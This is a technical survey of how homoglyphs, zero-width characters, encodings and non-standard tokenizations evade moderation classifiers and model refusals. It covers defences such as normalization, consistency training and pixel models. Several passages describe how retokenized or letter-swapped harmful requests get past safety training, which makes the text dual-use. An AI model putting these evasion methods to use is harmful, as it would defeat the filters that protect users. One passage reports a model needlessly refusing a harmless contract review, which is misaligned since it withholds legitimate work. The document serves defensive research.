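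Training the classifier on skeletons would remove the mismatch, but the text would still have lost information. "Burn" and "bum" would be the same word, and so would the Russian "сор" (litter) and the English "cop". The table also treats the Turkish dotted and dotless i as equal, because they look the same once an accent replaces the dot, but they distinguish "ilik" (marrow) from "ılık" (lukewarm). The table has to be transitive, so if A and C both match B, they match each other, even if nobody would confuse them. The Consortium revises the table, so a platform that stores skeletons must recompute them for each new version.

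Faulty rewriting let attackers take over Spotify accounts in 2013, as paultendo recounts in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*. Spotify's software rewrote usernames into a standard form, but rewriting some unusual letters a second time changed the result. An attacker could register a name that the software treated as new at sign-up but converted to the victim's name during a password reset. The Consortium now guarantees that applying its skeleton steps twice gives the same result as applying them once, although production errors broke this rule in versions before 7.0.

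Some software rewrites text with the look-alike table anyway. *Confusable Detection*, the documentation for the programming library Translit, describes "normalization" from the table alongside detection. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for a classifier that receives only English, because most of the distinctions lost belong to other languages.

### How browsers check web addresses

Web browsers use look-alike rules as the Consortium intended. A fake bank can register an address that looks like the real bank's, so the browser must choose whether to show the address as written or in a coded form that begins with "xn--". Paultendo describes a 13-step policy in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. The policy checks which scripts the address mixes and compares its skeleton with those of popular sites. Firefox restricts the mixing of scripts but doesn't use skeletons.

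To check for mixing, a program looks up each character's scripts and keeps only those that all the characters share. Five letters of "rеfund" are Latin and one is Cyrillic, so they share no script and the string counts as mixed. Digits and most punctuation belong to every script, so "Circ1e" passes as Latin, although its skeleton matches that of "Circle".

The check also passes words written entirely in one script that look like words in another. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "сігсӀе", which consists only of Cyrillic letters. It suggests considering the rest of the address, because the word would be normal before the Russian ending .рф but suspicious before .com. It warns that flagging every string with a look-alike in the other alphabet would catch many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

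This method suits web addresses better than messages, because addresses are short and a browser can compare them with a list of well-known sites. A mistake also does little harm, since the user sees an ugly address but can still open the page. Moderators have no such list for threats or fake refund notices, which could use any word in the language, and a false alarm may delete what somebody wrote. Skeletons are therefore most useful to moderators for protecting particular names, such as that of a bank or a platform's support team.

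### Coverage and fonts

Paultendo counts about 6,565 characters that the table maps. About 1,400 of them map to a single Latin letter or digit, and NFKC already changes more than half of those, which leaves 605 that need the look-alike table. Paultendo maintains namespace-guard, a library for checking usernames and similar identifiers, and so has a professional interest in finding gaps in the official table. Paultendo has published the code and data, but software compared the images, and no people judged the results.

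Paultendo reports two of these measurements in *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*. In the first, the developer rendered 1,418 pairs from the table in 230 fonts from Apple computers and scored how similar the images were, with 1 meaning identical. Only 49 pairs, or 3.5%, reached 0.7, the developer's threshold for high risk. In the second, the developer searched 23,317 letters and digits outside the table, excluding Chinese and Korean characters. The computer had fonts for 12,555 of them, and 793 of those scored at least 0.7 against a Latin letter or an ordinary digit.

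The Consortium removed a pair only if its characters were always distinct at common sizes, so two characters that look alike in a single font stay in the table even if their average resemblance is low. The first result therefore doesn't mean that 96.5% of the table is wrong. Whisper, a security company, also found that resemblance depends on the font. It tested 2,402 look-alike pairs with three combinations of fonts and drawing software, and only 400 were confusable in all three. A moderator usually doesn't know which font a recipient's phone will use, and the table lists the same pairs for every font.

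The figure of 793 probably overstates the danger to ordinary readers. Two-thirds of these characters scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and only 21 scored 0.95 or more. Nearly half resemble l, i or j, which are little more than vertical strokes. NFKC converts at least one, a mathematical m, to an ordinary m. The comparison also stretched every character to the same size, so a tiny mark could match a tall letter. In *When shape similarity lies*, Paultendo found that 11.5% of the scored pairs had extreme differences in natural size, and these differences would stand out in a line of text. Readers whose phones have no font for a rare character see an empty box instead.

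Coverage is weaker still for readers of other scripts. In *Who does confusable detection actually protect?*, paultendo writes that the Consortium's first concern was fake addresses in Latin letters. The same developer's *248 cross-script confusable pairs that no standard covers* describes a later search that compared 12 scripts with one another and found 248 unlisted resemblances between non-Latin characters. A platform that used only the official table would protect its English-speaking users better than its Thai or Georgian ones.

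### Letter sequences and split characters

The table covers some resemblances between sequences of letters, although Paultendo has written that these are outside its scope altogether. It contains 2,103 mappings from a single character to a sequence, including m to "rn". It can't match two different sequences that look the same. The Unicode Consortium's example is the Tamil word "shri", which has two spellings that begin with different letters but look identical on some very common platforms. Those letters normally look quite different, so mapping one to the other everywhere would confuse ordinary Tamil words with one another.

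English has the same problem. In some fonts, "cl" looks like "d". A table could record this by replacing every "d" with "cl", but then "dear" and "clear" would have the same skeleton. Each resemblance added to the table helps catch altered words but also merges some ordinary ones.

A computer search for such resemblances produces many that no reader would notice. In *"oy" is ѹ*, the developer Paultendo compared all 676 pairs of small Latin letters with about 133,000 single characters in 245 fonts. A loose threshold gave 571,753 matches. At that threshold, "re" matched "m" in 108 fonts and "rn" matched it in only 95, although Paultendo dismisses "re" as noise. Only 322 matches remained after Paultendo required a close average resemblance in at least three fonts. Fixed-width fonts produced no matches at all, because two letters always take up twice the space of one.

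These difficulties are greater in Chinese, because many characters consist of parts that are characters themselves. The character 好 (good) combines 女 (woman) and 子 (child), and a writer can split it into 女子, which a reader may recognise as a stretched 好. But 女子 is also an ordinary word for "woman". A table must either join the two parts everywhere, which corrupts that word, or leave them apart, which misses the altered spelling. A reader uses the rest of the sentence to decide which is meant, but a table of characters doesn't take that context into account.

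The official table also depends on specialists to judge which whole Chinese characters look alike. In a March document (Unicode Consortium, 2026), the group that maintains the table asks colleagues who work on Chinese, Japanese and Korean to review some proposed pairs, because it lacks the expertise to review them thoroughly. Similar-looking Chinese forms raised the miss rate of large models in the moderation test by Wang and colleagues.

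### Normalizing before training or before judging

A developer can rewrite text for a classifier when preparing the training examples or at inference, when the finished classifier judges a new text. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested rewriting at each stage separately. Their program detects AI-written text rather than harmful text, but it faces some of the same alterations. Their rewriting replaced look-alike characters using their own table, simplified quotation marks and dashes, removed accents and invisible formatting characters, and collapsed extra spaces.

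They trained the detector on raw or normalized examples and then gave it raw or normalized texts from RAID, a public test with 672,000 items, some unaltered and some altered in various ways. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, it caught these shares of the AI-written ones:

| Training examples | Texts to judge | Caught overall | Caught when unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
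| normalized | raw | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| raw | raw | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| normalized | normalized | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| raw | normalized | 96.6% | 97.0% |

The poor result in the first row came almost entirely from two alterations. The detector caught 11.1% of texts with look-alike letters and 1.1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw examples raised these figures to 85.8% and 73.8%. Adding normalization at inference raised both to 97.0%, the same as for unaltered text.

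Normalizing the training data did harm because it deleted useful examples. RAID's training data contains the same articles in several altered versions. After Mady and colleagues normalized them, some altered articles were identical to the originals, and routine deduplication removed them. This eliminated 35.4% of a sample of 1,892 items. The detector then never saw look-alike characters or zero-width spaces in training, so the raw ones in its input at inference were new to it. It also had fewer training examples overall, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of normalization from that of a smaller training set.

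Only the first row differs from the others by a clear margin. Mady and colleagues trained each version once, and when they retrained one from different random starting points, its score varied by more than 10 percentage points. The 2-point advantage of raw over normalized training, when both detectors received normalized texts, could therefore be chance. There is better evidence that normalizing at inference helps. It helped in all four of their comparisons, including two with a variant of the detector, and the same two alterations caused the losses in an older detector that works differently.

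The 97.0% result comes from a case where the table covered every substituted character. Normalizing restored the original text in RAID exactly, so the detector never saw the alterations. Any look-alikes missing from the table would have stayed in the text, and the detector would have had to rely on its training to handle them. This is a good reason to keep altered examples in the training data even if the benchmark shows only a small gain from them.

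Rewriting the text in two other collections, which contained no altered characters, left the main measures unchanged to four decimal places. But every text in the study was in English, and Mady and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for other scripts.

### The cost to ordinary writing

Removing accents can recover disguised English words, and it does little damage in English, where "café" and "cafe" are the same word. Eger's readers had almost no trouble with accents added to English words. In Spanish, however, ñ and n are different letters. "Año" means year and "ano" means anus, so a classifier that received New Year greetings without accents might flag them as obscene.

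Joining characters pose a similar problem. Removing all invisible formatting characters would delete the joiner that combines a woman and a laptop into a single emoji for a woman who works in technology, leaving two separate pictures. It would also misspell the Malayalam word for eyewitness, as the Unicode Consortium points out. For identifier systems that aim to represent these languages naturally, the Consortium recommends allowing joiners only where they normally affect the letters around them. This rule is still imperfect for Tamil, which needs a joiner in just one case. Most of the Tamil sequences it permits look the same with or without the joiner.

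Stricter rules can catch legitimate writing too. In March 2026, David Corbett told the Unicode Consortium that a proposed test for misplaced invisible characters would wrongly flag Duployan, a shorthand script. The test treated two identical invisible characters in a row as suspicious, but Duployan uses such sequences to show several letters overlapping one letter. Few people write Duployan, so a platform probably wouldn't notice the mistake from its overall rate of false alarms.

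Mixed scripts are much more common. The standard defines levels of strictness for identifiers, and the stricter ones allow Latin letters alongside Japanese, Chinese or Korean but not alongside Cyrillic or Greek. They would reject "Toys-Я-Us" and "Teχ" (with a Greek chi), which the Consortium lists as examples. Mixing scripts is also normal for a Russian customer asking for a "USB-кабель" (USB cable). Mathematicians also have reasons to use unusual characters. According to paultendo, the designers of the programming language Rust chose NFC over NFKC partly because mathematicians wanted to use two forms of the Greek letter pi as different symbols, and NFKC merges them.

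A moderator can avoid some of this damage by rewriting only a copy for the classifier and leaving the published message alone. The classifier can still misjudge the copy, so the rewriting should also be selective. "Rеfund" has one Cyrillic letter and five Latin ones, and a program could replace just the Cyrillic letter. It would leave the Russian word "сор" unchanged because all its letters are Cyrillic, and it could treat the two parts of "USB-кабель" as separate words. The program would still miss an English word spelled entirely with Cyrillic look-alikes, unless it also checked whether the rest of the message was in English.

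## Judging the tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, each represented by a number. Changing one letter can shift where the tokenizer splits the text, so a small edit can greatly alter what a classifier receives.

### How a swapped letter breaks a word

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds its vocabulary from a large collection of text. It starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, such as "r" and "e", and joins them into a new piece, "re". It then counts again, repeating the process until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) lists sizes from about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3.2 to 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3.

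To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from the smallest pieces and applies the same joins in the order it learned them. "Refund" is common enough that the joins usually rebuild the whole word. In "rеfund", a Cyrillic е separates "r" from "fund", and the tokenizer learned no joins across it from ordinary text. It might produce "r", "е" and "fund". Each of these pieces is common in some texts, but they hardly ever occur in that order.

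Replacing a few characters can therefore alter most of the tokens. Paultendo cites a study by Creo and Pudasaini in which replacing 10% of the characters with look-alikes changed 70% of the tokens from one of OpenAI's tokenizers. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If every token has five letters, the chance that none of them is replaced is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each of the other tokens breaks into three pieces, 100 tokens become 59 intact ones and 123 fragments, so fragments make up about two-thirds of the new sequence.

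### What a small classifier loses

A classifier represents each token as a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. After thousands of labelled examples, the numbers for "refund" may lead it to flag a scam when the word appears near "urgent" and "card details". The sequence "r", "е", "fund" never appeared in those examples, so it doesn't have this effect, and the classifier's output depends on the words that remain intact.

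*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured this loss in a detector of AI-written text, which faces the same difficulty as a safety filter. The detector, which used a small 2019 language model called RoBERTa, caught every unaltered sample. It missed 13% when look-alikes replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, and 41% when they replaced 20%. Replacing 30% caused no further misses, perhaps because the detector was by then responding more to the strange characters than to the words.

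Much of the problem lies in the training examples. Mady and colleagues' detector caught most texts with look-alike letters when its training data included such letters, and very few otherwise. Developers can also change how the classifier splits text into tokens. Meta's documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a small classifier that screens prompts, lists a refined tokenization method meant to resist fragmented tokens and manipulated spaces, but gives no separate figure for how much it helped.

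### Understanding a text without judging it

A large model can work out an altered word from the rest of the sentence. The comprehension test described earlier, detailed in Paultendo's *The new DDoS*, used three invented documents: a software licence, a consulting contract, and discharge instructions for a heart attack patient. One version of the contract contained altered words whose loss would reverse a clause, such as the "not" in "shall not be limited". GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read all 70 altered words correctly.

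This evidence is encouraging but thin. One person ran this small test in a day. The 70 readings came from five runs on the same contract, with the models set to answer as consistently as possible, so they are much weaker evidence than readings of 70 different words would be. The test also counted the risky terms that each model listed, which was a noisier measure. Sonnet found an average of 26.2 out of 30 in the clean licence, 22.0 after three substitutions and 28.0 after twelve. More substitutions are very unlikely to have helped, so the variation is probably chance, but it could easily hide a small loss.

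Sonnet told the user about the strange characters in four of the five contract reviews, but GPT-5.2 never did. When paultendo asked directly whether the document showed signs of manipulation, GPT-5.2 identified every kind of substitution. It could evidently recognise the alterations but did not treat them as relevant to reviewing a contract. A safety judgement may fail in the same way if a model understands a request but does not connect it to the reasons for refusing.

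Paultendo argues that filters fail on altered text because they look for particular tokens, while large models reconstruct the meaning. The post cites a study by Sarabamoun in which attacks using look-alike letters succeeded 58.7% of the time. But the targets were seven open-source language models, with success rates from 10% to 92%, so the study doesn't measure how often separate filters fail. A better example is a finance study by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, which paultendo also cites. They altered company names in news headlines, and FinBERT, a small model for financial text, failed to link 99.1% of the headlines to the right share. Identifying a share requires the exact name, which the rest of the headline may not supply. Paultendo still overstates the contrast with large models, which also missed more of the altered messages in Wang and colleagues' moderation test.

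A platform could close the gap by having a large model restore the text before a classifier judges it. In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu tried replacing non-Latin characters with a marker and asking a language model to fill in the blanks. Unlike a table of look-alikes, this method can handle a character nobody has catalogued. It suits text that should be entirely in Latin letters, since a Russian message would become all blanks. The platform would also have to run a large model on every suspicious message, which may cost more than running the classifier.

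### One string, many token sequences

Look-alike letters change both the string and its tokens, which makes it hard to tell which change confuses a model. Researchers can separate the two by changing only the tokens, because the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution". Suppose the vocabulary contains this word, the pieces "re", "ol" and "ution", and every single letter. The tokenizer would normally produce the whole word as one token, which is the standard or "canonical" sequence. But "re", "v", "ol", "ution" spells the same word, and so do ten single letters. Nine sequences are possible in all, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

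Language models see almost only standard token sequences in training, yet they handle non-standard ones fairly well. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that with randomly chosen tokenizations, Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 kept 73.1%. Splitting all text into single characters reduced these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. The models that did best on normal text also lost the least. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compared a model's answers to the same string tokenized in different ways and found that this tolerance also varies by language.

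Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, asked whether a model's refusals survive retokenization as well as its comprehension does. They gave OLMo-2-7B, an open model, 200 harmful requests that they had kept out of its later training. It gave no unsafe answers when the requests used the standard tokens. The rate rose to 22.8% with random sequences that used 21 to 40 extra tokens, and to 40.0% with sequences that an automated search had selected to weaken refusals. Every version of a request had the same bytes, code points and appearance on a screen.

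These percentages probably overstate the danger. They count answers that another model, Llama Guard, labeled unsafe, and when Wolf and colleagues checked 56 such answers from an earlier run, only 39 complied with the harmful request. A second automated judge gave lower rates throughout. With either judge, however, the training methods described below greatly reduced the number of answers labeled unsafe.

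To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers applied two probes to its internal activations. One distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and they called it the refusal probe. The other sorted harmful requests into six topics, such as fraud or malware. They trained both on standard tokens and then applied them to 63 other harmful requests:

| Tokens of the request | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
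|---|---|---|
| standard | 100% | 76.2% |
| random, with as many extra tokens as the selected ones | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| selected to weaken refusals | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time, so the model still represented much of what the request was about. The selected sequences disrupted the topic no more than random ones did, but they roughly halved the refusal probe's accuracy, so the model had mostly lost the signal that normally leads it to refuse.

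To test whether the loss of this signal caused the unsafe answers, Wolf and colleagues took 80 altered requests that the model had answered unsafely and added the signal back to its activations while it answered again. The share of unsafe answers fell to 5%, compared with 92.5% when they added a random signal of the same strength. The model could still refuse, but the altered tokens had not triggered the refusal. Adding the signal would not work as a defence, since it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless requests.

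The result also matters for safety classifiers that are probes, such as the first stage of Anthropic's newer system, since nonstandard tokens could weaken the signal they rely on. Wolf and colleagues tested only one fairly small model, using a probe trained only on standard tokens, so their figures can't be applied to Anthropic's system.

People who type into a chatbot cannot choose the tokens, because the service's tokenizer always splits their text in the standard way. The attack requires a model that people can run themselves or a service that accepts token numbers directly. Such a service could protect itself by converting the numbers back into text and tokenizing it again, which would restore the standard sequence. This would not help against a Cyrillic е substituted for a Latin e, because that substitution changes the text itself.

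### Training a model to ignore the cuts

Wolf and colleagues tried to restore the refusals with consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way however a tokenizer cuts the prompt. It uses two copies of the model and repeats these steps:

1. The original copy, which never changes, reads a prompt in standard tokens and writes a continuation.
2. A program cuts the same prompt in eight random ways, using about 3.6 times as many tokens on average.
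3. The copy in training reads each version, and the program compares its predictions for each token of the continuation with those of the original copy.
4. The program adjusts the copy in training to reduce the differences on the standard version and the two random versions where they are largest.

The main variant measures the difference for one version t of a prompt as

D(t) = Σⱼ KL( P_original(· | standard prompt, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) ‖ P_trained(· | t, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) )

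Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the continuation, and P is a model's prediction for the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two predictions match and grows as they differ more. Another variant compares the two copies' internal activations at the end of the prompt. Neither variant needs anyone to label requests as harmful, because the original copy already refuses harmful requests in their standard form.

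Only the prompt is recut, because a model trained to predict randomly cut text would have to guess the cuts. With nine equally likely ways to cut "revolution", even a perfect model could give each only a one-in-nine chance. Wolf and colleagues prove that this uncertainty raises the lowest error that training can reach, while recutting only the prompt does not. When they trained one model on heavily recut answers, 42% of the tokens it wrote departed from the standard cut, compared with less than 0.1% when they recut only prompts.

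The table shows the results for OLMo-2-7B. The last three columns give its scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, with changes in percentage points.

| Further training | Attack success | Harmless questions refused | Knowledge | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.0% | 6.5% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 68.2% |
| similar, but with standard prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
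| consistency of predictions | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| consistency of activations | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| imitation of fixed answers to recut prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |

Training for consistent predictions reduced attack success from 0.400 to 0.020. It lowered accuracy somewhat, but similar training on standard prompts lowered it about as much, so the loss may come largely from further training of any kind. Training the model to imitate fixed answers protected it equally well but harmed it more. The 23.5% for refused questions is from a single run, though, and two repeats gave 9.2% and 11.0%.

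The training data needed both harmful and harmless requests. When Wolf and colleagues trained on harmless prompts alone, the attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time, even though the model's activations for recut harmful requests had become much more like those for requests cut the standard way. Training on harmful requests alone made the model refuse 46.5% of ordinary instructions. A mixture with 29% harmful requests avoided both problems, and the refusal probe then detected 92% of the attacked requests.

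Protecting the smaller models reduced their capabilities more. On Llama-3.2-3B, consistency of predictions lowered attack success from 32.0% to 0.5%, but the instruction-following score fell by about 22 points. On Gemma-3-4B, consistency of activations lowered the mathematics score by 54 points. A company would be unlikely to accept that loss in a general chatbot, although it might matter less in a model that only classifies text.

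The training also protected the models against random spelling errors, although it included no altered characters. Changing eight characters in each harmful request raised the untrained OLMo model's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 19.5%, while the trained models' rates stayed at 1% or less. This suggests that misspelled requests cause trouble partly because they produce odd tokens, although Wolf and colleagues didn't test look-alike characters separately.

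Protection carried over unevenly to other attacks. Against an attack that appends text to the request, consistency of predictions raised the attack's success rate on OLMo from 65.5% to 81.6%. Consistency of activations lowered the rate to 45.5% and was the only variant that helped against this attack on all three models.

Steger and colleagues studied a simpler defence: training the model on examples split into tokens at random. They trained Llama-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, to answer questions about the letters in words. After normal training it answered 94% correctly, but only 6.1% when the researchers used the most damaging splits they could find. Training on random splits raised the worst-case score to 69.6%, with little or no loss of accuracy on standard tokens.

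How the random cuts were chosen affected the results. An earlier method splits a token in two, then may split the halves again, so it can never produce "re", "vol", "ution" if the vocabulary lacks both "revol" and "volution". Steger and colleagues instead gave every sequence with the same number of extra tokens an equal chance, and their models resisted the worst cuts better. Their tests covered only question answering, and questions about letters may depend on the cuts more than most. Accuracy also doesn't reliably predict refusal, as the models trained on harmless prompts showed, so a developer who wants reliable refusals has to test them directly.

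### Odd tokens as a warning sign

Despite these weaknesses, there is a good case for giving a safety classifier the tokens. The protected model receives tokens, so a classifier with the same tokenizer gets the same input. A different tokenizer will split unusual text in different places, so the classifier's judgement may not apply to what the model receives. The splitting of unusual text into many short tokens can also help with detection, because ordinary writing seldom breaks up this way.

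Zychlinski and Kainan, who work at the software company JFrog, use this to detect encoded prompts. Their filter computes the average number of characters per token:

CPT(s) = number of characters in s ÷ number of tokens in s

The filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result falls below a threshold. In one example, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher replaces each letter with the one three places further along the alphabet, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter flags the ciphered version and passes the original. The filter requires no training or knowledge of the cipher, and it adds almost no computation because the text has to be tokenized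 anyway.

In tests on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, the filter classified between 99.1% and 99.9% of the texts correctly, with thresholds from 2.69 to 2.92 depending on the tokenizer. The encodings were a letter cipher, reversed text, binary digits, Base64 (a common way to write computer data as letters and digits) and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, such as 4 for A.

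Despite its high accuracy, the filter seems to raise false alarms fairly often. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, it scored the same 99.6% on four very different encodings, which suggests that it caught nearly all the encoded prompts and that most of its errors were on the ordinary prompts used in every comparison. If so, it wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the ordinary prompts, 16 times the rate that Anthropic reports for its newer system. At that rate, if one prompt in a thousand were encoded, the filter would raise about eight false alarms for every encoded prompt it caught.

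Non-English messages would probably raise more false alarms. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the measure could not reliably separate Chinese and Arabic from encoded English. They suggest running GPT-2's older tokenizer, which learned mainly from English, as a second check. It often cuts a Chinese character into several meaningless pieces, and the lengths of the decoded pieces then add up to more than the length of the text. For ordinary or encoded English, the two lengths are equal. The check identifies text in another script, but it doesn't help with a language such as Welsh, which uses Latin letters and seldom appears in tokenizers' training text.

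Long surnames, chemical names and product codes would probably fragment for the same reason. Code often contains identifiers and keys that look random, and programmers have ordinary reasons to paste Base64 into a chatbot. The filter can flag all of this harmless text because it detects only whether text is unusual.

The filter is also likely to miss light alterations, and its test did not include look-alike letters. In paultendo's test, replacing 57% of the lowercase letters in a contract with look-alikes raised GPT-5.2's token count from 881 to 4,567. If the clean contract had 4.8 characters per token, the altered one would have about 0.9, far below the threshold. But altering only the words that could reverse a clause raised the token count by just 9%, which would leave about 4.4 characters per token, too many for the filter to flag.

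To catch encoded passages within normal text, Zychlinski and Kainan apply the measure to a few tokens at a time. This could still miss a single swapped letter. Suppose a tokenizer cuts "your rеfund today" into five tokens, with "r", "е" and "fund" in the middle. With its spaces, including one before "your", the phrase has 18 characters, or 3.6 per token, which is high enough to pass. A higher threshold would catch this phrase but would also flag many more names and technical terms.

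A low score is therefore better treated as a reason to examine text more closely than as a reason to block it. Paultendo's test shows how blocking can affect harmless text. Sonnet refused every time to review a harmless contract surrounded by blocks of gibberish made of look-alike characters, even though the contract itself was unaltered.

### Encoding characters instead of tokens

A classifier doesn't have to use the protected model's tokens. Google's *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has no vocabulary and represents each word by its characters. It first writes the code point of each character as 24 binary digits, using up to 16 characters per word, which gives 384 digits. A small neural network with about 230,000 parameters then turns these digits into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained this network on words from 157 languages, along with misspelled versions,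 so that a word and its misspellings would receive similar lists.

Under this scheme, a small change to a word makes a small change to the classifier's input. The code points of the Latin e and the Cyrillic е differ in three binary digits, so the swap in "refund" changes 3 of the 384. Under BPE, the same swap can replace the word's only token with several unrelated ones. But the binary digits don't record a letter's shape. The Latin letters e and d differ in only one digit, so "rdfund" starts out closer to "refund" than the Cyrillic spelling does, although "rdfund" would look much stranger to a reader.

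Bursztein and colleagues compared RETVec with other methods in a small classifier that sorted news stories by topic. Three programs that alter characters to cause errors succeeded 67.8% of the time against BPE and 44.8% against RETVec. They succeeded 45.6% of the time against RETVec's binary encoding of characters without its second stage, so nearly all the benefit came from the encoding. But the attacks still reduced the RETVec classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 51.7%.

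RETVec also did well on real spam. According to Google's *improving text classification* (2023), using it in Gmail's spam filter raised the detection rate by 38%, lowered false alarms by 19.4% and cut the use of Google's AI processors by 83%. The gain in detection was probably smaller than the 38% suggests. Bursztein and colleagues report that RETVec caught 38% of the spam that the previous model had missed, which raised the share of all spam caught by about half a percentage point, with false alarms held at 0.80%. The old model must therefore have missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. That is still a useful gain for a service that handles so much email.

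RETVec works less well for chatbots, which have to write text as well as read it. A BPE model writes by choosing one token at a time from its vocabulary, and RETVec has no vocabulary to choose from. Bursztein and colleagues briefly tried other ways to turn its numbers back into words, without clear success. A developer could use RETVec in a separate filter, but the chatbot behind it would still receive ordinary tokens.

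## Language models trained on pictures of text

Unlike RETVec, which encodes a character by the binary digits of its code point, a pixel language model works from the character's shape. Software draws the message as an image, and the model receives the pixels instead of tokens. It needs no vocabulary and can take in any character that some font can draw. Some researchers built these models mainly to handle many languages at once, and others mainly to cope with altered text, which token-based models often misread.

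### From a string to a prediction

Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modelling with Pixels*, introduced a model called PIXEL, which classifies a text in five steps:

1. A renderer draws the text as a single line on a strip 16 pixels high and 8,464 pixels wide, using Google's Noto Sans fonts.
2. The program cuts the strip into 529 square patches. An average English word covers about three of them, and the cuts can go through the middle of a letter.
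3. It multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix. This gives a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, to which the program adds numbers that record the patch's position.
4. An encoder with 86 million parameters processes all the patches together, so that the result for each one also reflects its context.
5. A small output layer turns the encoder's result into a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

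The encoder first has to learn the language. BERT, the 2018 Google model with which Rust and colleagues compared PIXEL, learned by guessing hidden words. PIXEL learns by guessing hidden pixels. During training, the program hides a quarter of the patches, in runs of one to six so that whole words often disappear. The encoder receives only the visible patches, and a second network, the decoder, tries to redraw the missing ones. Training reduces the error

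L = (1/|Q|) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − oᵢ‖²

The sum runs over Q, the set of hidden patches that contain text. For each patch i, xᵢ is the true pixels after rescaling and oᵢ is the decoder's guess. Redrawing a missing word requires working out which word it was, so the encoder has to learn about grammar and meaning as well as shapes. In one passage, PIXEL filled a gap using the name "Barack Obama", which appeared much earlier, at the beginning.

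Rust and colleagues trained PIXEL on about 3.1 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, roughly the same text that BERT was trained on. They then replaced the decoder with an output layer and finetuned the model (trained it further) on labelled examples. PIXEL can't write text because it produces pixels instead of words, so it wouldn't work as a chatbot. It can still work as a classifier, which only has to produce a label.

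### Why look-alikes come out alike

In a token-based model, each token has its own embedding, and two embeddings have no connection until training gives them one. A pixel model calculates the embedding from the picture. If x and x′ are the pixels of two patches and E is the learned matrix, then

‖Ex − Ex′‖ ≤ ‖E‖ · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖E‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any difference. If a font draws the Latin e and the Cyrillic е identically, the right-hand side is zero, and the model receives exactly the same input for both spellings of "refund". If the font draws them slightly differently, the embeddings differ only slightly. This works without a table of look-alikes, so it also covers characters that nobody has catalogued. When Wang, Zhang and Xing (2020), in *Word Shape Matters*, turned pictures of single letters into embeddings, C, O, Q and G formed a cluster in several fonts.

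The inequality applies only to the first layer. Later layers can magnify small differences, and they must do so to distinguish c from e, which differ by one stroke. The inequality also doesn't help with strings that look different but that people read alike, such as "refund" and "REFUND", which the model must learn to connect from examples. A substitute letter that is slightly wider than the original also shifts everything after it along the strip, so the later patches contain different pixels even though no later letter has changed.

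### Translation from slices of a picture

A year before PIXEL, *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) described a translation system that takes pictures of text as input. The system draws each sentence as a single-line greyscale image and cuts it into overlapping slices. For Russian, the best slices were 20 pixels wide, with a new one starting every 10 pixels. A small image-processing network turns each slice into an embedding, and an ordinary translation model produces English from the sequence of embeddings.

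Salesky and colleagues trained a pixel version and a token version on about 200,000 sentences from TED talks for each language, without artificial alterations. They then altered every eligible word in the test sentences. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language and alteration | Tokens, clean | Tokens, altered | Pixels, clean | Pixels, altered |
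|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, with Latin look-alikes | 25.4 | 1.6 | 25.0 | 22.0 |
| Arabic, with added vowel marks | 32.1 | 1.7 | 31.6 | 25.2 |
| German, two neighbouring letters swapped | 33.6 | 1.9 | 35.1 | 25.9 |
| German, inner letters scrambled | 33.6 | 6.5 | 35.1 | 16.9 |
| German, digits in place of letters | 33.6 | 0.7 | 35.1 | 1.2 |
| French, digits in place of letters | 36.7 | 0.3 | 36.2 | 0.7 |

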